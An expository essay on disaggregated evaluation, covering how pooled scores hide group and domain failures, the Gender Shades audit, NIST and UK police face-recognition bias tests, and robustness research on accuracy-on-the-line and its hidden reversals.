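# Disaggregated evaluation: what fairness auditing offers to robustness reporting by domain

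## Pooled scores, groups and domains

Disaggregated evaluation is the practice of measuring an AI system separately for each group of people it affects, or for each source of data it runs on, instead of giving one overall score. The idea is older than AI. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares the practice to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that clinical trial results be reported separately by race, gender and age. In machine learning, disaggregated evaluation is mainly used in fairness research, and the best-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems. Researchers who study robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its data change, have more recently begun to split their scores by hospital, camera or region.

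The usual alternative to disaggregated evaluation is a pooled score, a single performance figure for all the test examples, whatever group or source they come from. Developers calculate it by running the system on a test set and dividing the number of right answers by the number of examples.

### What goes into a pooled score

Suppose a test set of n examples divides into k groups. Group i has nᵢ examples, and the system's accuracy on them is aᵢ, so it gets nᵢ·aᵢ of them right. Adding up the right answers and dividing by n gives

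A = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₖ·aₖ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/n.

The pooled accuracy A is the sum of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. A small group therefore has little effect on the total, however badly the system performs on it. Barocas and colleagues give a simple example in which a test set has 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every group A example right and every group B example wrong, so its pooled accuracy is 90% even though its accuracy for group B is zero.

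If a group with share w has accuracy a, and everyone else has accuracy b, the formula can be rearranged as A = b − w·(b − a). The gap, b − a, therefore lowers the pooled score by only w times its size. For a group that makes up 2% of the test set, a gap of 40 percentage points lowers the pooled score by 0.8 percentage points.

A pooled score guarantees a minimum accuracy for a group only if the group's share of the test set is larger than the overall error rate. The errors in a group cannot outnumber the errors in the whole test set, so aᵢ is at least 1 − (1 − A)/wᵢ. If pooled accuracy is 95%, a group that makes up half the test set must have at least 90% accuracy, and a group that makes up a tenth must have at least 50%. A group that makes up a twentieth or less has no guaranteed minimum. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the smallest groups, which are the most at risk of neglect.

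Often nobody chose the weights, and they depend only on how many examples each source contributed, which may have little to do with where people will use the system. If the system in the 90/10 example is used in a place where half the people belong to group B, its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the system is unchanged.

Some benchmark designers set the weights by hand for this reason. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that extracts the contents of documents, averages scores within its core collection and within each group of deliberately difficult cases. It then combines those averages with fixed weights, so adding pages to a group does not increase the group's influence.

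That removes the effect of sample size, but under any set of weights a good result in one group can still make up for a bad one elsewhere. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that no choice of positive weights prevents this. Suppose the most important component has weight w. One system scores 0 on that component and 1 on everything else, for a total of 1 − w. A second system scores b on everything, with b above zero and below 1 − w. The first system gets the higher total despite failing completely on the most important component. In the 90/10 case, a rival that got 85% right in both groups would lose to the system that gets every member of group B wrong. The paper concludes that a composite score may rank systems that have already met a safety requirement, but should not be used to decide whether they have met it. Nearly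 equal averages call for the same caution, since two fake-news detectors in *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) average 91.58% and 91.63% while their weakest domains differ by 2.7 points.

### When the sum holds

The formula works only if each example belongs to exactly one group, and real groupings often break this condition. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of robustness benchmarks, includes a dataset that groups online comments by which of eight demographic identities they mention. A single comment can mention several, so the identities' shares of the data no longer add up to one, although accuracy for each identity is still meaningful.

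The measure also has to be an average over individual examples. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call such measures decomposable. Accuracy qualifies, because each answer counts as 1 or 0. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a diagnostic model flags, also qualifies, but it averages over sick patients only, so each group's weight is its share of the sick patients.

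The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure in medicine, is generally not a weighted average of the scores for each hospital. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, and in a pooled test set many of those pairs contain patients from two different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On new X-rays, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, but 0.931 for both together, which is higher than any weighted average of the two.

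This is explained by the case mix, the proportions of positive and negative, or easy and hard, cases at each place. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model can do well on the pooled set by identifying which hospital an image came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Pooled AUC can therefore be higher than the AUC of every group, whereas pooled accuracy always lies between that of the best and worst groups.

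### Groups and domains

A group is a set of people who share an attribute. For a chest X-ray model, women are a group, and so are patients over eighty. Women over eighty are an intersectional group, which is a group defined by two or more attributes.

A domain is a source or setting of data, such as the hospital that took the X-ray. Koh and colleagues give every example in their benchmarks a domain, as well as an input and a correct answer. Their domains include 323 wildlife cameras, five hospitals, 2,586 writers of product reviews and 8,421 code repositories. They also use the word for the demographic identities in the comments dataset. The mathematics is the same whether the label stands for a hospital or a religion, but the difference matters for most other purposes because people, unlike cameras, have a claim to decent treatment. It therefore helps to keep "group" for people and "domain"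 for sources of data.

Koh and colleagues treat any dataset as a mixture of domains in certain proportions, and the mixture can change in two ways. In domain generalization, a model meets domains that were not in its training data, as when an X-ray model trained at two hospitals is used at a third. In subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same but their proportions change, as when one of the two original hospitals comes to supply most of the patients. This changes the weights in the pooled-score formula but not the accuracy on each domain. Many real cases involve both kinds of change.

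Evaluators often summarize the separate accuracies with the accuracy gap between two groups or domains, or with worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group or domain they report.

### Accuracy at home and away

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. For the X-ray model, that means new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source, here another hospital. Zech and colleagues call these "internal" and "external" performance. Models are still commonly applied to data from new sources. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied classifiers trained on NIH X-rays to other hospitals' data and found a different mix of errors at each.

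It is easy to read too much into the difference between the two accuracies, because they come from different patients. The new hospital may have harder cases, so that even a model trained there would score lower. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to hold the test data fixed and vary the training data. They concede that this is often impractical because it requires many labelled examples from the new domain.

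In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy relate across many models. They trained a large and varied set of models on data from one source, then tested each model on held-out data from that source (in-distribution) and on data from another source (out-of-distribution). They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model, and for many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a straight line. This pattern, in which out-of-distribution accuracy rises nearly linearly with in-distribution accuracy across models, is called accuracy on the line.

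The axes of that plot are not ordinary percentages. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, which bends any trend near the top, so Miller and colleagues stretch the scale with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It sends 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2, so the step from 84% to 98% takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 84%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the condition as

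|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a·Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε

for every model, where a is a constant that fixes the slope and ε is a small tolerance. Their chest X-ray case shows the pattern at work. They trained models on four X-ray datasets to tell images with some abnormal finding from images with none, and tested them on a fifth, from a hospital system that had played no part in training. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86.

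A model can lose a lot of accuracy in a new domain and still sit exactly on the line, because the line usually does not follow the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. Where the line holds, it helps in choosing between models, since a hospital can pick the model that scores best on its own data and expect it to be among the best elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. A more basic problem is that each point on the plot is a pair of pooled scores, and Salaudeen and colleagues found that pooling can hide large subsets of the data on which the trend reverses.

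### Two questions and one table

Fairness concerns who bears a system's errors, while robustness concerns whether the system still works after something changes. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, part of the user guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, describes the task roughly as identifying which groups of people a system might disproportionately harm, and how. One of the harms it lists is "quality of service", where a system works much better for one group than for another. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international standard's definition of robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary. A system can fail to be robust even if its performance declines equally for everyone.

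Yet both lead to the same piece of paper. To learn whether a system serves some people worse, an evaluator needs a figure for each group. To learn whether it survives a change of hospital, an evaluator needs a figure for each hospital. Fairlearn's main tool prints a table of this kind, with one row per group, beside the overall score. Its guide recommends including the number of examples in each row, so that readers can see where chance might account for a difference. Here is such a table for an invented test of 1,000 chest X-rays, split in two ways:

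| Row | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 901 | 90.1% |
| Women | 450 | 405 | 90.0% |
| Men | 550 | 496 | 90.2% |
| Hospital 1 | 600 | 564 | 94.0% |
| Hospital 2 | 300 | 276 | 92.0% |
| Hospital 3 | 100 | 61 | 61.0% |

The same 901 correct answers look even when split by sex but very uneven when split by hospital. A fairness evaluator who split them only by sex would have missed the failure at Hospital 3, as would a robustness researcher who reported only the top row.

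The rows also let readers calculate the new pooled accuracy if the hospitals' shares of patients change while performance within each hospital stays the same. They only need to put the new shares into the formula. If Hospital 3 supplied half the patients and the other two a quarter each, pooled accuracy would be 77%. Readers can't calculate this from the pooled score alone, because many different tables give the same 90.1%.

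Fairness researchers have been quicker than robustness researchers to report a separate score for each group or domain. Koh and colleagues typically judge models by their worst domain when the domains are familiar and only the proportions change. Their motivating example, poor performance on under-represented demographics, comes from fairness research. For unseen domains, such as new hospitals or new cameras, they typically aim for a low average error. The approaches differ because fairness evaluators usually know their groups in advance, whereas robustness researchers want to learn about hospitals they have not tested yet. The average over several unfamiliar hospitals is a natural estimate for the next one, but it is a poor estimate if the hospitals differ as much as the three above.

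The historical question is how far fairness practice anticipated what robustness researchers have recently discovered by splitting their scores. The practical question is which parts of that practice still apply when a row stands for a hospital or a camera instead of a group of people. Fairness evaluators have years of experience in choosing the rows, measuring small ones, interpreting gaps and publishing the results.

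## What the audits of face-analysis systems did and found

Researchers reported face-recognition results separately by category long before audits made the practice well known. Barocas and colleagues trace the practice to the early 2000s, when studies compared performance across poses and lighting conditions, and across races, sexes and ages. Pose and lighting are features of the photograph, not the person, so those early studies already broke down results by domain as well as by group.

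Some evaluations of face-analysis systems lacked important breakdowns. In 2015 NIST tested nine algorithms that label a face as male or female, and found performance on women's faces 1.8% to 12.5% lower than on men's. It also compared people from ten countries, using country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of the ten was in Africa or the Caribbean. Some developers gave no breakdown by race or sex. One team, for example, announced 97.35% accuracy in 2014 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that the field treated as its standard test. One estimate put that set at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) give both examples in *Gender Shades* and set out to supply the missing breakdowns.

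### A benchmark made from parliaments

The audits tested gender classification, in which software labels a photographed face "female" or "male". Companies sold it as one feature of larger face-analysis services and did not explain whether the label meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru call the two-way label reductionist, but used it because the services and benchmarks did.

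Before testing any service, "Gender Shades" examined who was in two existing benchmarks. NIST had released IJB-A in 2015 as a deliberately diverse collection of 500 public figures. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a classifier could have got every one of them wrong and still scored above 95%.

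Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of national parliaments. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They used parliamentarians partly because their identities are public and governments post their portraits under permissive licences.

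The portraits are easy to classify because the sitters cooperate, face the camera under steady light, and either smile or look neutral. Buolamwini and Gebru call this an optimistic sample and expect higher error rates on everyday photographs.

"Gender Shades" labelled people by skin type instead of race for two reasons. Skin varies widely among people who share a racial category, so a benchmark could include many Black people and still contain few with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. The labels followed the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types.

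The analysis then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". This loses detail, but many labels that are off by one type, a likely error when someone judges skin from a photograph, still fall in the correct group. The scale itself is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white.

### What the classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. None of the three companies documented how well its classifier performed on any existing benchmark. The table gives the error rates for Microsoft and IBM, along with each group's share of the new benchmark and of IJB-A. It omits Face++ because the published group rates for that service do not average to its published overall rate. The bottom row is calculated from the other figures.

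| Group | Share of Parliaments benchmark | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pooled, Parliaments shares | | | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Pooled, IJB-A shares | | | 2.2% | 5.1% |

IBM's classifier mislabelled more than a third of darker women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time, but only about one in 300 portraits of lighter men. Darker women made up about a fifth of the benchmark and about three fifths of the classifier's errors. This disparity isn't visible in its pooled accuracy of 87.9%, which looks mediocre but usable.

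Splitting the results by gender or skin tone alone would have revealed a problem but understated it. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Face++ also did worst on that group.

IBM's service returned a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women, so a customer who looked at them would have had some warning. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label.

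### The same errors with a different mix of people

IBM's figures give a real instance of the pooled-score formula, with errors in place of right answers. Suppose that IBM had tested its classifier on a set of people with the make-up of IJB-A, and that its error rate for each group stayed the same. The pooled error would be

"Gender Shades" (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of parliamentarians and reported error rates by gender and skin type. IBM's classifier misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. In IJB-A, an existing face benchmark, these groups make up 4.4%, 16.0%, 20.2% and 59.4% of subjects, respectively. With the same group error rates on a benchmark of that composition, the classifier's overall error would be about 5.1% (0.044 × 34.7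 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3), which would not reveal the much higher error rate for darker-skinned women.

Reweighting the groups to match IJB-A lowers the pooled error from 12.1% to about 5.1% without any change to the classifier. Darker-skinned women's contribution to that error falls from 7.4 points to 1.5. Adience's mix, which has far more lighter-skinned women than IJB-A's, would give an error of about 6.6%. A company that tested only on IJB-A's mix could have advertised about 95% accuracy in good faith.

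This calculation assumes that the error rates would be the same on other photographs, which is probably false. The pictures in IJB-A vary much more in pose, lighting and expression than official portraits do, so a real test on them might well have produced more errors in every row. The reweighted figure shows only the effect of changing the mix of people and is not a prediction of IBM's score on IJB-A.

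### The check within South Africa

The benchmark's design left one obvious alternative explanation, which is that a domain effect looked like a group effect because the classifiers might have done worse on certain parliaments' photographs rather than on certain people's faces. Skin type and country nearly coincide in the benchmark, where 96.9% of the European parliamentarians are lighter-skinned and all of those from Senegal and Rwanda are darker-skinned. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose.

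Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether differences between the photographs explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone. Its 437 portraits had resolution comparable to the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of any country in the set. They showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. If the photographs explained the gap, it should have shrunk or vanished there.

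Error rates for darker women remained high when the comparison was limited to South African images. IBM's was 33.1%, compared with 34.7% in the full benchmark, and Microsoft's was 23.8%, compared with 20.8%. Microsoft made no errors on anyone else in the South African set. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that the image characteristics of each country do "not fully account for" the differences in error rates between groups.

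Darker men seem to have had high error rates mainly in worse photographs, whereas darker women had them even in good ones. Microsoft's error rate for darker men was 6.0% in the full benchmark but zero in South Africa. South Africans were about 192 of the 318 darker men, so all of Microsoft's roughly 19 errors fell among the other 126, an error rate of about 15%. Nearly all of those 126 men were from Senegal and Rwanda. The same arithmetic for IBM gives 5.7% in South Africa and about 21% elsewhere. Portraits from Senegal and Rwanda varied more in pose and lighting than the rest, which may explain the gap, although the men themselves also differ from country to country.

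Some of the South African subgroups are also very small. IBM's perfect score for lighter-skinned women there is based on about 27 people, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would classify all 27 correctly about a quarter of the time.

The check rules out one cause of the gap but does not identify another. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. Other researchers have since investigated the cause. A re-audit of the same companies found that they had acted on the gap.

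### NIST's 2019 study

*Gender Shades* did not test face recognition, although people often cite it as if it had. A face recognition system compares two photographs rather than labeling one. It scores their similarity and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. One-to-many matching searches a database for anyone who resembles the person in the photograph.

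Either kind of system can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or match photographs of different people (a false positive). Patrick Grother of NIST explained that a false negative on a phone may only mean a second attempt, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to face-recognition errors by March 2026.

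NIST had tested commercial face-recognition systems for decades, mainly reporting aggregate error rates. In December 2019 it published its own disaggregated evaluation, by race, sex, age and country of birth. *Gender Shades* helped prompt that work, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The evaluation was much larger than an academic audit, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four collections of photographs. NIST reported false negatives and false positives separately for each group.

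Most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups, according to the NIST announcement reprinted in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. The size of the difference depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. NIST found an important exception in some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms, which showed no detectable differences in false positives (summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics, 2019). A gap in one product was therefore poor evidence about another, and NIST advised anyone running such a system to check how their own algorithm behaved. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* noted that NIST also urged caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's.

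### The method spreads to speech

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues applied the same method to speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They found that all five had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. The word error rate is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

Koenecke and colleagues also tried to find out whether the gap came from the speech recognisers' acoustic models, which handle sounds, or their language models, which handle how words follow one another. As outsiders, they could not test each part of the commercial systems separately, so they compared Black and white people speaking the same sequence of words. Barocas and colleagues explain that differences in vocabulary and phrasing cannot cause the gap when the words are identical, so it very probably comes from the acoustic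 models. Like the South African check, this comparison held one factor fixed to see whether the gap remained.

### NIST's current results

NIST now publishes demographic results as developers submit new algorithms. For one-to-one matching, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, covers five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The test for false positives compares high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate, 3 in 100,000, when these comparisons are pooled across groups. The table lists each algorithm's rates for its best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

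NIST explains the two kinds of error differently. False negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that does not adjust for height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even in pristine images, mainly because two people's faces are alike, and a group's rate can be high if few of its members were in the training data. Better cameras and lighting could narrow a gap in false negatives but would do little about one in false positives. This distinction resembles the one between domains and groups, except that a fault in the camera can affect one group more than another.

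NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, applies the design to one-to-many searches. NIST uses 858,098 visa-style portraits to search a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. It divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia). Country of birth is again a proxy for ethnicity, so NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents.

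Six years after the first study, the size of the gaps between groups still depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST's examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of each ratio comes from the makeup of the database. Someone who is not in it is more likely to match a stranger if it holds many people who look like them. Its largest group is nearly nine times the size of its smallest, and it contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. As a rough correction, if we assume that false matches come from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the 200-fold difference for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold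 and the 19-fold difference for West African women grows to about 50-fold. NIST warns that its figures do not transfer to other databases and recommends using them to compare algorithms on this one.

### The search tool used by British police

UK police run around 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use a Cognitec algorithm that dates from 2020. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm for differences by sex, age and ethnicity (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

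The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It mixed these with about 180,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

In searches for people who were present, the tool with no threshold ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 cases, which left little room for a gap between groups. Problems appeared in searches for people who were absent, because every candidate is then a false positive. A threshold removes weak candidates, but a high one also removes some correct matches. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

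| Group | Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 2.7% across all searches, but almost 10% for Black women and zero for white men. Reporting one rate for all Black people would have given 5.5% and hidden a large difference between women and men. Only 60 Black women took part, so their rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the difference from Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

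Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes every false positive, but the rate of correct matches then differs between groups. The tool correctly matched 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, and Black men had the lowest rate of the six groups. No group has the worst results at both thresholds.

The Home Office says the tool finds a true match in more than 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the tool reached hit rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, which is where the false positives occurred. The Home Office acknowledged that the tool was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but did not quantify the difference in its summary.

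In a calculation like the one with IBM's error rates, the laboratory found that 34% of searches for absent people returned at least one false candidate at a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups. The figure fell to 15% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the ethnic make-up of England and Wales in the census, and to 13% with the make-up of recent arrests. White people have low false positive rates and make up most of both populations, which lowers the average. The rate for Black women at that threshold was 71.6% under all three weightings.

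Reweighting also changes who is at risk. The harm from this kind of search falls mainly on people in the database whom the software wrongly proposes as candidates, and most of them belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph. White men made up 4% of false candidates when the searches were evenly balanced and 29% when they were weighted by arrest numbers. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the fairness of the results more than bias in the algorithm does.

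The findings came out in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known for more than a year and had successfully argued against a measure to address the bias, complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

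The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers. Across a wide range of thresholds, from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every person who was present and returned no false positives, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

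Gaps reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. At a setting that gave 5% false positives overall, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. At a setting that found 95% of correct matches overall, the algorithm found 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men, a statistically significant difference. The perfect result may not hold in practice if police photographs take the algorithm outside the range in which it performed well.

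The test photographs give limited evidence about how the system performs on police search images. They came from smartphones, digital cameras and selfies, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. CCTV, dashcams and doorbells are among the usual sources of police search images. The laboratory reported results for carefully chosen groups of people and for each source of test photographs, but it had none for CCTV, the domain most likely to cause trouble. It warned that poorer images can shift the similarity scores and call for a different threshold.

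Police inspectors reported on retrospective facial recognition searches in November 2026. They found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead to follow up, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Auditors also found users searching with photographs that were blurred or contained several faces.

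## What robustness research found when it split its own scores

Auditors of face-analysis systems knew which groups of people they wanted to compare. Robustness researchers could have compared hospitals, cameras or regions, but for several years their pooled results gave them little reason to examine any of these separately. On many benchmarks, models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on shifted data. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, seemed to settle a worry about what models learn.

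Almost every published plot of many models sloped upwards, meaning that models that scored better on data like their training data also tended to score better on other data. Researchers had worried about spurious correlations, which are patterns that help to predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If most cats in a training set are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can do well by looking at the background. The more it relies on the background, the better it scores on similar photographs and the worse it scores on dogs in living rooms. If models often learned such shortcuts, the plots should slope downwards, with the models that score best on familiar data scoring worst elsewhere.

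### The evidence for the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their out-of-distribution performance against their in-distribution performance. They measured how well a straight line fitted each plot with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of it. It was 0.996 for 219 models tested on a re-creation of ImageNet, a much larger set. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. They concluded that improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance.

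One of their tests was already partly disaggregated. For satellite images, the out-of-distribution score was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. The scores of 162 models still fell close to a line (R² of 0.984), with models that did better on familiar images also doing better in their worst region.

Their theory suggests why lines are so common and when they should fail. It treats the examples of two classes as clouds of points in d dimensions, with spread σ around each centre. Moving to the new source multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres by an amount β in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

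|Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

The right-hand side is the largest departure from the line, and it shrinks as d grows. With 100,000 dimensions and δ at 5%, the square root is below 0.01. A random push in so many dimensions almost never lines up with the features a particular model uses. The result depends on the push being random. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the push's direction.

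The exceptions were also substantial. On slides of breast-cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. For wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

### How a score can rise while part of it falls

An upward line on pooled scores doesn't rule out a downward one underneath. Suppose a wildlife test set is 80% day images and 20% night images, and compare two models:

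| | Day (80%) | Night (20%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Change | +15 points | −10 points | +10 points |

The day images add 0.8 × 15 = 12 points to the pooled score and the night images subtract 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the score rises by 10 points. Someone who reads only the last column would miss that the tool has become worse for a ranger who works at night.

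In general, if night images make up a share w of all images, the pooled score rises whenever the accuracy lost at night is less than (1 − w)/w times the accuracy gained by day. Here that ratio is four. Model 2 could get every night image wrong and still tie with Model 1 at 68%.

Suppose several hundred models are spread evenly between these two, and their accuracy at the training cameras rises with their accuracy by day. At the new camera, pooled accuracy then has a correlation of +1 with accuracy at the training cameras, and night accuracy has a correlation of −1. (A correlation runs from −1, a perfect downward line, to +1, a perfect upward one.) Anyone with day and night labels could find this reversal by splitting the scores, but without labels they would have to search for it.

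### Reversals that researchers found before 2025

In an early image-by-image analysis, *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) plotted how often models classified each image correctly against their overall accuracy. More accurate models did better on most images but worse on some. In a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, only the more accurate models recognised the ball, which led them away from the label "Dalmatian".

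Kaplun and colleagues then collected such images on purpose. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, ran them on a compatible set of photographs, and kept the 100 images in each of ten classes on which performance worsened most as overall accuracy rose. As models improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. Accuracy also fell for a second type of network that had not been used to choose the images.

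A wrong label produces the same pattern, because a better model is less likely to predict the wrong label. To guard against this, Kaplun and colleagues kept only images that a version of CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, had classified correctly. That version therefore scores 100% on the final set, so the high scores of CLIP models are weak evidence that large-scale training fixes the problem. However, networks pretrained on ImageNet also showed a positive trend.

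Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, measured accuracy on named parts of the data instead of hand-picked images. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, typically with 90% of the training examples from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and plotted accuracy on the two groups against each other. Where the data contained a spurious correlation, such as cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, the points followed a curve they call a "moon shape". On one side of the curve's turning point, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose, while on the other side both rose together.

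A controlled experiment suggests that the spurious correlation is the cause. Liang and colleagues kept the number of training images at 10,000, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, and changed only how strongly the correct answer (air or land) correlated with whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. The stronger the correlation, the more the points curved. In datasets with a rare subpopulation but no spurious correlation, the points fell along the familiar line when plotted on a probit scale. So the rarity of a subpopulation was not enough to make better models do worse on it.

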